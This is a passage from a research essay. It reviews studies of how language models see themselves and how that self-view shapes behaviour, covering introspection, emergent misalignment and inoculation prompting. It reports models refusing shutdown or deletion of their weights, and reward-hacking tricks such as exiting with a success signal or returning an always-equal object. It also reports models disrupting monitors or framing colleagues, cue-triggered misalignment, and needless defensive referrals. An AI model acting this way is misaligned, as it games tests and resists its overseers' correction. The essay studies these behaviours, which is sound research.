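The obvious way to test for imitation is to change the topic. Lehr and colleagues got similar results with Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so the effect isn't peculiar to Putin. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in language models, warns that unfamiliar content only rules out word-for-word recall. A model may still have learned the general pattern of results that this kind of experiment is supposed to produce. The choice effect could help test this because the older literature and the large replication disagree about it. Researchers could train two small models, one with the psychology literature and one without, and see whether both show the choice effect.

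*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes agents that run on language models and follow decision rules taken from Festinger, Aronson or Bem. These simulations can help work out what each theory implies, but if an agent has been given Bem's rules, its behaviour isn't evidence that language models follow them on their own.

### How models react to their own text

A model can only treat its own words differently if something in the network distinguishes them from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in how certain a model is about what comes next. They measured uncertainty as entropy,

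$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to each possible next piece of text *v*. If two pieces are equally likely, *H* is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent, *H* is 0.06.

Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all five sets of answers. Every model was more certain when processing its own answers than when processing any other model's, so the effect can't be due to one model writing unusually predictable prose. A version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pre-trained was no more certain when processing the post-trained Llama's answers than when processing the others. The effect was also absent in the smallest post-trained models, which had about 2 billion weights, and was largest in those with about 70 billion.

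Part of the explanation is that a model usually predicts its own text well. The network keeps track of how likely each piece of text was under its earlier predictions, and its next prediction becomes more certain when the preceding text was likely. When post-trained models were given an open-ended request, their topic was also mostly determined before the first word, and they became less certain if the experimenters forced them to begin on another.

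In one family of models, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and at that stage only when the text was in the assistant's turn. The model had learned to respond differently to text in its own turn from examples it had not written. This is relevant to the comparison with an actor drilled in someone else's lines, since enough drilling evidently makes those lines familiar in a way that other text is not.

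Cummins and colleagues went too far in suggesting that authorship makes no difference to a model. But a model that predicts the next word with more certainty in its own text than in other people's hasn't thereby drawn a conclusion about itself, such as whether it is kind.

Models can also judge whether they wrote a text, with mixed success. In G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama 3.1 read one-sentence summaries of news articles and answered whether it had written them. It answered yes with a probability of about 0.85 for its own summaries and near zero for human-written ones. It also answered yes for summaries by the version of Llama that had only been pre-trained, which suggests that it was judging whether it could have written the text. When the same network had written the summaries in the role of a pirate, the probability was only 0.05, compared with 0.89 for the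 role of a librarian. The model recognized the Assistant's voice rather than everything its own weights had produced.

G. then had the model judge authorship while playing 22 such roles. The pirate claimed 97 percent of the dragon's summaries, but the dragon claimed only 30 percent of the pirate's. For the more colorful characters, the best predictor of whether they would claim a text was how much less surprising it was to them than to the Assistant. A dragon's summary is presumably much more surprising to the Assistant than to a pirate, which would explain why the pirate claims it. This comparison resembles the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, with the Assistant as the standard alternative. G. tried other characters as the alternative, and none predicted the claims as well. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model identifies its text much as a well-informed stranger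 would, based on who was likely to have written it.

### Words put in a model's mouth

Forged answers can test Bem's account against one on which agents remember what they meant. If people infer their attitudes from their behavior, they should accept a forgery that looks like their own answer. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this with a paper survey of moral opinions, using a magic trick to reverse some answers after participants had given them. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

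In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on trivial preferences. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. If a model always chose indie games, they might forge an earlier reply praising blockbusters and then ask for its final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 stuck with the forged preference about two-thirds of the time. When asked afterwards, it recognized that the forged reply wasn't its own in only about 9 percent of cases. It did better when they forged part of its reasoning instead (35 percent), and it never disowned text that it had really written.

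Bem would predict that a model with weak preferences goes along with the forgery, but the essay's slant could produce the same result. The cases in which Claude returned to its usual answer are more informative. It mostly did so without identifying the earlier reply as forged, so it had some leaning of its own that the transcript didn't override. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to spot a forgery, while a preference they didn't share mainly made them more likely to abandon the forged answer. A fairer test of Bem would add questions on which a model has no steady preference, where forged replies should have the most influence.

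None of this shows whether a model that disowns a forgery is consulting anything beyond the text, since it could reread the conversation and judge that the words don't sound right. Lindsey (2025) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident.

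Lindsey then reran the conversation, adding the pattern of internal activity associated with bread to the network's activity *before* the forced word. The transcript was identical, but Claude now more often said that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern afterwards, while Claude was processing the question about its intention, had no similar effect. The matching pattern also reduced denials more than patterns for random other words did. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker or absent in other models.

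An outside observer with only the transcript would have to give the same verdict both times. Since Claude's verdict changed, it must have depended partly on an internal state from before the word appeared. This counts against the view that models know their own intentions only by reading what they have said. The result is still compatible with Bem's theory, since he expected people to rely on inner cues when these are clear. The invented reasons also fit his theory, because Claude explained its behavior with a plausible story unrelated to the real cause.

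The inner cue may be crude. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated, on large open models, a related experiment by Lindsey in which a model has to detect and name a pattern that researchers have added. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words like "apple". A model might likewise disown "bread" because of a signal that the word was unexpected, without any record of the word it would have produced instead. Lindsey also warns that added patterns are artificial and don't occur in training.

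The strongest support for Bem would be evidence that a model infers its opinions from the transcript rather than from its internal activity. Researchers could forge a statement by the model, giving an opinion on a subject where it has no settled view, and tell it either that it had chosen to give that opinion or that it had been ordered to. If Bem is right, the model should adopt the opinion mainly when told it had a choice, ignore it when the same words come from the user, and answer much the same way whatever pattern the researchers add to its earlier internal activity. If the added pattern determines the answer, the model is relying on something an observer can't see.

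## Does training on behavior change a model's view of itself, and does that view change its behavior?

Anthropic's warning about needless referrals holds only if training on a behavior changes Claude's view of itself, and that view then changes how Claude behaves in other situations. Either step could fail. Training might make a model defensive without changing how it describes itself, or change its self-description without affecting its behavior elsewhere.

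Training may change both a model's view of itself and its behavior without the first change causing the second. For example, training might alter the network so that the model both acts defensively and calls itself defensive. If its view of itself has no effect on its behavior, correcting that view wouldn't change how it acts. But if the view *mediates* the effect, meaning that training changes behavior by changing the view, developers could protect a model's behavior by protecting its view of itself.

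### Describing a behavior that training never named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without naming it, then asked the models about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that had learned to make risky choices and answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code could say "The code I write is insecure". These models had no record of their choices to read, so they must have relied on something training had left in their weights.

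*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) followed such self-descriptions through two rounds of training. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from about 0.07 to 0.71, then fell to 0.43. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.14. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers. But after the second round, the models, especially the smaller ones, had largely stopped calling themselves harmful while still giving many harmful answers.

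How harmful training changes a model's view of itself also depends on the training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six harmful datasets and asked each copy which of two AI systems, one well behaved and one not, it resembled more. Copies trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the badly behaved system at least 96 percent of the time. Copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the well-behaved one, yet the worst of their ten answers to each question was harmful 65, 97 and 92 percent of the time, respectively. Still, these copies rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself (0.28 to 0.41, against 0.04).

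A model that correctly describes a trained behavior need not have inferred the description from its past conduct, as Bem argued people sometimes do. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a single vector to a network's internal activity can reproduce the whole effect of the training. If one vector makes the model more likely both to choose risky options and to call itself "risk-seeking", the choices and the self-description have the same cause.

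Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found more direct signs that a model's behavior and its reports about that behavior share a source. They trained a model to report whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change its answer, using labels based on its behavior before this training. The training also changed some of its answers. Where its old and new behavior differed, its reports matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time, provided that the training also kept its behavior fairly close to the original. When the researchers copied internal activity from one prompt to another, the effects on the answer and on the report were strongly correlated (0.89). The model seems to have used much the same computation to answer and to report, at least after it was trained to report.

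### Forecasts that fit other models just as well

The strongest evidence against this kind of self-knowledge comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). They measured how nine models from six companies behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, and asked the models to forecast the results. In the flattery test, each model forecast how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, with a separate forecast for each of many academic subjects. They tested three of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

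Each forecast's score was its correlation with the measured rates of misbehavior, so a model scored well if it predicted higher rates where it misbehaved more often.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
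| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The forecasts in the fourth row, where the question no longer refers to the model itself, are no worse than those in the third, so the third row is weak evidence of even modest self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's forecasts with every other model's behavior, and the forecasts fitted the other models almost as well as the one that made them (0.25 against 0.27). A different model given the same record made better forecasts, so the original model was not making special use of its own record.

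These controls would show little if all the models behaved alike, because a forecast about AI in general would then fit each of them. They behaved nearly alike on a test of factual knowledge, but in some tests of how models follow rules while using tools, up to 97 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. The models' forecasts of their own behavior mostly missed these differences.

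When asked about "you" rather than AI agents in general, models predicted better behavior. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to forecast how strongly they tended to say yes regardless of the question, even on categories they had not seen in training. One model's correlation rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. But the skill was narrow. One model improved from 46 to 74 percent at predicting features of its next reply to a given prompt, while its forecasts of its general tendencies barely moved (0.18 to 0.19). The training also changed how the models behaved, so they were partly describing their earlier behavior. *A Sense of Proprioception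 in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem of outdated labels and addresses it by training the model on reports about its current outputs.

These results are compatible with Betley's. His team gave each model one strong, unusual trait and asked about it in general terms, while Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models to rank many situations by how they would behave in each. A gambler can know that he takes risks without knowing whether he bets more on horses or on football. A trait that a single vector can represent may also be easier for a network to report than dozens of separate rates of behavior. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the network doesn't represent those rates anywhere in a form it could read.

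Training on behavior therefore sometimes changes how a model sees itself, but not reliably. Training on needless referrals might well teach a model to describe itself as cautious. But the rule affects an ordinary, mildly cautious assistant, which is closer to Blandfort and Pawar's models than to Betley's, and it could easily keep describing itself in the standard flattering way.

### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

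Testing the second step requires changing a model's view of itself without training the behavior being tested. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, did this by making five versions of each of five open models and teaching each version that "I" refers to a different thing: its weights, the process now running, its whole model family, its objective or its preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short exchanges about what counts as the same self and when that self ends. For instance, a version that identified with its weights learned that it would end only when no copy of them existed. Hao and Ho excluded any answer that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment, and used another AI model to check for such answers.

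They then asked each version to approve or decline a proposal to end one of the five things, and specified that the change would not affect performance. Averaging their results over the five models gives these refusal rates.

| Proposal | Untrained models | Version that identifies with this | Other four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights and delete all copies | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
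| Retire the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the objective | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho describe gains of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points over the untrained models. That can't be right, because the untrained models already refused to have their preferences replaced 97 percent of the time, which leaves no room for a rise of 24 points. The figures are close to each version's lead over the other trained versions instead. Compared with the untrained models, refusals rose by 18 to 43 points for the weights, the process and the family, and did not rise for the objective or the preferences. (One untrained model mostly declined to answer. Without it, refusals to replace the objective rise from 64 to 79 percent.)

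Training about the self does not seem to make a model more protective of everything about itself. Each trained version also considered four proposals to end something it had not learned to identify with, and in 14 of these 20 cases it refused less often than the untrained models did. Versions that identified with their family let their weights be deleted 95 percent of the time. However, versions that identified with the running process also became more protective of their family and their objective.

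Hao and Ho's questions about copies show the selectivity more clearly. Hao and Ho proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights and giving its work to another system. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74 percent of the time if the other system was an exact copy, and 18 percent if it was an unrelated model. The untrained models approved slightly more often for the unrelated model (58 percent) than for the copy (47 percent). Versions that identified with the running process, which would end in either case, rarely approved of either replacement.

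The training taught the models only what would end them, yet they treated ending as something to avoid. They probably got this idea from human writing, where nearly everyone who speaks of their own end would rather put it off. But the models were choosing in imagined scenarios, and each version was trained only once. The study shows that a self-description can change what a model says it would decide, but it didn't test what the model would do with control of a real server.

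Related evidence comes from *The consciousness cluster*, a 2026 paper by James Chua, Betley and two colleagues. They trained models to claim to be conscious, and according to Hao and Ho, the models then showed new preferences about shutdown, deletion, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Fiction often features conscious AIs that fear being switched off, so the training may simply have brought out that character along with its preferences. This explanation fits Hao and Ho's own results less well, because few stories feature an AI that identifies as a family of checkpoints.

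Weckauff and colleagues reused Chua's 600 training examples to test whether claiming consciousness affects how harmful a model becomes. Models trained to claim consciousness and then trained on bad advice rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on bad advice alone, but gave about as many harmful answers.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written as if by someone with a particular belief, such as "I am incapable". The models then favored that belief when answering kinds of questions the training had not covered, such as why something had gone wrong. The researchers also measured behavior outside imagined scenarios about the self. On factual questions that both versions could answer, the version trained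 on the "incapable" belief chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the version trained on the "capable" one. Stating the belief in the prompt, with no training, usually had a similar effect.

The models' judgments of other people shifted by nearly as much, including judgments of someone who never appeared in the training, so this result may not reflect a belief specifically about the self. The models may have learned that people in general are incapable. *The Quine Test* (2026) raises a similar doubt about self-descriptions that a model reads in its prompt. A model's own self-description moved it further from its usual behavior than unrelated prose did, but another model's self-description had about the same effect.

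### Whose acts the model learns from

Bem and Aristotle both wrote about people's own actions, so one might expect reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies, to shape the model's character more than supervised fine-tuning does.

The simple network that averages over a list of characters gives no support to this. A supplied reply *y* changes the score of character *k* in proportion to $P(k \mid y) - w_k$. Suppose instead that the network writes its own replies and training multiplies each change by the reward. The average change is then

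$$w_k\,(r_k - \bar{r})$$

where *r<sub>k</sub>* is the average reward that character *k* earns and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all the characters. If every reply earned the same reward, the two would be equal and the scores would stay where they were on average. So acting teaches this network nothing about itself, however often it acts. Only selection by reward does, and a reply with a reward of 1 has exactly the effect it would have had if a developer had supplied it. Aristotle's lyre player is different, because he gets more fixed in whatever he practices, with or without applause.

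Wu and colleagues found that, in real networks, a trained belief spread further when the training sentences appeared as the model's own replies. They presented the same sentences in four ways. In one model, the belief spread to new kinds of question by 22 percentage points when the sentences were the model's replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a man called Sam, 14 when they were entries in the model's thought diary, and 11 when they were examples on a worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. GPT-4o had written all the sentences, so the differences came from where they appeared in the conversation rather than who wrote them. Writing in the first person was not enough to produce the full effect, because the diary entries were also in the first person.

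This result fits the view that training examples are evidence about the Assistant, because a reply in the Assistant's turn is more direct evidence of its character than a remark about Sam. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that the effects of training a model in a role spread further beyond that role when it resembles the model's usual one. The researchers had a model play a "Playful Mentor", trained it to answer in that role as it would without one, and then trained it to cheat for reward in the role. A measure of how much the cheating stayed confined to the role fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

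Training a model on replies it wrote itself may change it less than training it on replies from elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on obvious lies, with an instruction that excused the lying. When tested with prompts resembling the training ones, models trained on their own lies tended to show less misalignment than those trained on lies from elsewhere. This makes sense if a reply the model would readily have written is weak evidence of a new character. But the instruction excusing the lies makes the comparison harder to interpret, and all the training was supervised fine-tuning. G. and Lindsey also point out that a model continuing from a supplied reply is in an unfamiliar state and may not behave as it naturally would.

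Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning can also produce broad misalignment, but they did not compare a model rewarded for its own replies with one trained on the same replies supplied to it. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Researchers could record every rewarded reply that one copy of a model writes during reinforcement learning, then train a second copy on those replies in the same order. If the second copy ended up with a different character, that would mean something about producing an act, beyond its content, shapes the agent.

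### A step or a side effect

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training changes a model's behavior by changing how it describes itself. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular artistic tastes, which surprisingly also causes emergent misalignment, and added to the training data descriptions the model had given of itself beforehand. These reduced misalignment more than the same amount of ordinary helpful text. The method worked less well against training on insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's answers to "Who are you?" largely unchanged. We would expect this pattern if bad training does part of its harm by disturbing the model's view of itself.

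In a second experiment, two open models were trained to answer randomly when asked which of two summaries they had written. This worsened the effects of bad training, whether it came before or after that training. In a third, the original GPT-4.1 was trained on a misaligned copy's descriptions of itself and became at least as misaligned as the copy.

Each result has another possible explanation. A model's description of itself is full of statements about being honest and helpful, which might protect the model even if they described somebody else. Training a model to give random answers might damage it whatever the questions are about. Models can also pick up traits from another model's text even when the text is unrelated to those traits, and Tagade and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened in the third experiment.

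Weckauff and colleagues report three models that were widely harmful but identified with the well-behaved AI, which is evidence against the claim that harmful behavior spreads only through a bad self-description. The patterns of internal activity that tracked harmful behavior were also nearly independent of those that tracked self-assessment. A defender of the claim could answer that a model's statements about itself are a poor guide to how the network represents it. That may be so, but testing the claim would then require some other measure of the self-model.

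Nobody has yet shown that training on behavior changes a model's later behavior by changing how it describes itself. Hao and Ho showed that changing self-description can change later choices, so this is possible, but their study didn't use training on behavior to change the self-description. For now, the evidence mostly fits at least as well with training changing self-description and behavior separately.

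Researchers could distinguish the two with an experiment on the referral rule. They would train three copies of a model on the same needless referrals and add different statements to the training of two of them.

| Added statements | Defensiveness elsewhere if self-view mediates | Defensiveness elsewhere if it only accompanies |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | High |
| "I put the person I'm helping first" | Low | High |
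| The same, about a different assistant | High | High |

If the second and third copies both became less defensive, the cause would be the kind words, whoever they described. The researchers would need to confirm that the second copy still made needless referrals. They would also need to confirm that it described itself as caring when asked in new ways, since it could have just memorized the statements.

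The size of the effect would also matter. Suppose that an untrained model is defensive in 5 percent of unrelated conversations, the second copy in 10 percent and the third in 28 percent. Training would have added 23 points, and protecting the model's view of itself would have removed 18 of them, or about 78 percent. If the second copy were defensive in 27 percent instead, Anthropic would still have reason to avoid the rule, but not because of what Claude would come to think of itself.

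## Does an excuse for an act change what a model learns from it?

If training on an act changes a model because the act is evidence about the Assistant, a good excuse should limit the change. Bem likewise predicted that people would learn little about themselves from what they were paid or ordered to do. The closest thing to a test in language models is inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on bad replies but add an instruction to the prompts that asks for or permits such replies. The replies stay the same, so any difference in what the model learns must come from the prompts.

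### The same bad reply with two prompts

Suppose a training example asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers, and includes one test, which checks that the function returns 6 for the list 1, 2, 3. The reply is a function that always returns 6. In the ordinary version, the user asks only for the function, so the reply is a cheat. In the inoculated version, the user adds that the code should pass this test and fail on everything else, so the same reply does what the user asked. Researchers fine-tune the model on many inoculated examples, then test it on ordinary requests without the added sentence.

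Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did this with Qwen 2, a model with 7 billion weights and no post-training. After training only on cheating solutions, the model cheated less on new problems if the training prompts had asked for cheating than if they hadn't. With two of the four instructions tested, it also solved more problems correctly than before training. The method also worked on models that learned to agree with users about arithmetic, to rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or to write toxic replies on Reddit. Instructions that produced more of the bad behavior in the model before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

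Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the method independently. They trained models on Spanish answers written in capital letters, then tested them with requests for concise answers. When they had instructed Qwen 2.5 to use capitals during training, it gave 96 percent of its test answers in Spanish with normal capitalization. When they had instructed it to speak Spanish, it gave 75 percent in capitalized English. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts also nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1, whether the training data contained insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular artistic tastes.

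Tan and colleagues also re-examined a control from Betley's study in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained this way had not become broadly misaligned, but they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the excuse. Bem would likewise expect a person with a good external justification to learn the act without the wider malice.

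### Cheating in Anthropic's production training

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning on small, artificial datasets. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested an excuse during reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

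The researchers first taught a model some ways to cheat, either by training it on documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. One trick was to exit the program with a success signal before any test could fail. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to whatever answer the test expects. They then trained the model on coding tasks where these tricks worked, and it learned to use them.

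Learning to cheat on the coding tasks made the model broadly misaligned. The researchers found this by testing it in unrelated situations, including ones where it could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Ordinary safety training then removed the misalignment on chat-like questions. But according to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the model used tools.

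Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the spread from cheating to other misaligned behavior by 75 to 90 percent, even though the tests did not repeat the excuse. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude. Adding the excuse to finished transcripts and fine-tuning a model on them still left it misaligned, especially in tests with tools. The excuse may therefore need to be present when the model acts, although the second experiment also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

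MacDiarmid and colleagues think the excuse breaks an association the model learned in pre-training between cheating and being misaligned. However, a model may look for more ways to cheat if its prompt says cheating is fine.

The result has not been easy to reproduce. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of their models learned to cheat, but misalignment spread unevenly to other behavior. One model framed a colleague in 65 percent of tests yet gave bad answers to only 2.5 percent of Betley's questions. They also trained a small model under six different instructions, including one that asked it to hack, one that said hacking was okay and a neutral one. It learned to cheat under all six. Misalignment on the monitoring and colleague tests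 was highest with the inoculation prompts, though Anthropic's finding implies it should have been lowest. This is weak evidence against that finding, because there was only one training run per instruction and the training settings may have limited the spread of misalignment.

### Why calling a model evil can protect it

When a user asks for insecure code for a class, the model has an excuse, in the ordinary sense, for writing it. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't provide one, since being told he was cruel wouldn't excuse a man for hurting someone. But if the network averages over a list of characters, both prompts should change what the model learns from writing the code.

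Training there moves each character's score in proportion to the change in that character's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 1 percent chance of being malicious, and that a malicious character is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code without being asked.

| Training prompt | Probability of malice before the reply | Likelihood ratio | Probability after | Push toward malice |
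|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for code | 1% | 20 | 16.8% | 15.8 points |
| Insecure code wanted for a class | 1% | 1.05 | 1.05% | 0.05 points |
| "You are evil" | 99% | 20 | 99.95% | 0.95 points |

The network learns little from writing the code when the request says it is for a class, because a helpful character would write it too. It also learns little under the "evil" prompt, because it already predicts a malicious speaker. Bem likewise expected people to learn little from their acts when they had an external justification, as with the class, or clear inner cues, as with the "evil" prompt. Unlike a person's inner cues, though, the "evil" prompt can be added by a developer during a training example and then removed. The prompt itself does not teach the network that the Assistant is evil, because this kind of training usually adjusts the weights to predict only the reply, not the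 prompt.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a measure of how much an instruction *s* explains a reply *y* to a request *x*:

$$A = \ln P(y \mid x, s) - \ln P(y \mid x)$$

If the instruction raises the probability of the reply from 2 percent to 60 percent, *A* is ln 30, or about 3.4. The larger *A* is, the less the model's general tendencies have to change in training to account for the reply.

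On this account, a reason in words shouldn't be necessary. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small set of extra weights to produce an unwanted behavior, attached them while the model learned its task, and then removed them. On average, this suppressed the behavior at least as well as prompts did, though the estimates were imprecise. It also worked for hate speech, where prompts failed because the model refused requests to write it. An explanation based on excuses can account for that failure, since a decent person wouldn't write hate speech on request either, so the request doesn't explain much. But it can't account for the success of the extra weights, because they didn't give the model a reason for the behavior.

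### An excuse or only a cue

The prompt might teach the model when to be bad, whereas both accounts so far assume that it keeps the model from learning to be bad. If every bad reply in training follows the same sentence, the model can learn to misbehave only after that sentence. It would then look harmless once the sentence is removed, even if it had drawn no conclusion about its character.

| Test | If the prompt works as an excuse | If it works as a cue |
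|---|---|---|
| Train with a fixed but irrelevant sentence | Misbehavior spreads as usual | It spreads less |
| Train with a reason that excuses the act without requesting it | It spreads less | It spreads less, but no less than with an irrelevant sentence |
| Train with the same excuse in thousands of wordings | It spreads as little as with one wording | It spreads more than with one wording |
| Bring the training sentence back afterwards | The model does only what the sentence excuses | Broad misbehavior returns |

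Early results suggested that an excuse does change what a model learns. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not protect against emergent misalignment, and neither did a sentence that closely resembled a working prompt but didn't mention the errors in the code. In a similar comparison, Wichers and colleagues told Qwen 2 that its code would be judged on passing the test, "even if this means not writing a general solution". This instruction worked, and it comes close to excusing the cheat without requesting it. An instruction with almost the same wording, but about using Python 3, was one of a group of unrelated instructions that did much worse. Anthropic notes that some of Wichers and colleagues' prompts protected this model without first making it cheat, so making the act more likely beforehand can't be the whole explanation.

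Riché and Warncke (2026) later found, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, that irrelevant sentences often do have an effect. Fixed, arbitrary prompts can keep what a model learns from carrying over to conversations without them. When they reworded the inoculation prompt in many ways, both the wanted and the unwanted behavior often came back, as the cue explanation predicts.

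The most direct comparison is in a blog post from August 2026, *inoculation prompting hides misalignment*. Its author trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a model with 14 billion weights, on the same bad medical advice, changing only the training prompt. The copies then answered non-medical questions with no added prompt.

| Training prompt | Misaligned answers | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 0% |
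| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% | 100% |
| Neutral facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes | 14.3% | 69% |
| 2,500 paraphrases of the "evil" sentence | 16.7% | 61% |

The untrained model gave 3.7 percent misaligned answers, and the last column shows how much of the rise from that level each prompt prevented. Neither explanation fits these results on its own. If only the excuse mattered, facts about mosquitoes would have done nothing and the paraphrases would have worked as well as the original. The paraphrases may, however, have been less effective at making an untrained model misbehave. The facts should have come closer to the "evil" sentence if all that mattered was a fixed cue, although using three facts may have weakened the cue. The "evil" sentence most likely worked both as an excuse and as a cue.

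### What comes back with the prompt

The same experiment also tested each copy with its training prompt restored. On eight questions, the copy trained with neutral facts gave misaligned answers 0.4 percent of the time without those facts and 22.6 percent with them, while the untrained model given the same facts stayed at 0.2 percent. New facts about the Sahara or pianos had much the same effect on the trained copy, as did the false statement that Iceland has many mosquitoes, but an instruction to use complete sentences did not. The prompt had clearly become a cue for misaligned answers in this copy, and many other factual statements could also trigger them.

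The copy trained with the "evil" sentence gave 36.8 percent misaligned answers when the sentence was included again. The untrained model gave 39.7 percent with the same sentence, so training had not added to the sentence's effect. Training had still taught the copy the bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to that advice, its answers to new medical questions scored 0.05 without the sentence and 0.79 with it.

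The author also measured the copies' internal activity along a direction associated with misalignment. When given their training prompts again, all three inoculated copies moved about halfway back to the misaligned one, regardless of what the prompts meant. This shift is limited evidence of misalignment, because a copy trained on *correct* medical advice had also moved considerably along that direction.

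Dubiński and colleagues found that even training prompts that offer an excuse can leave cues that trigger misaligned answers. They retested Betley's control, in which users wanted insecure code for a good purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure with the same cue was only 0.3 percent, so the excuse seems to have prevented nearly all of the wider change, at least in that model.

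The excuse explanation fits their experiment with obvious lies less well. The training instruction told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. When the model was given the same instruction again after training, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6 percent of questions that had nothing to do with trivia. If it had learned only to lie when asked, it should have answered those questions honestly, as the instruction said. The figure was still 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the lies itself.

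The cues can also be hard to predict. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the "evil" sentence, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew misaligned answers that they did not draw from the original model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark where bad behavior belonged, and found that a sentence negating the word often still triggered the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that bring back more of the behavior also put the network in a state closer to the one the training prompt produced. Using the inoculation prompt only on examples that may contain the bad behavior partly addresses the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that giving the clean examples varied, ordinary prompts reduced leakage on average.

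### How far the human parallel holds

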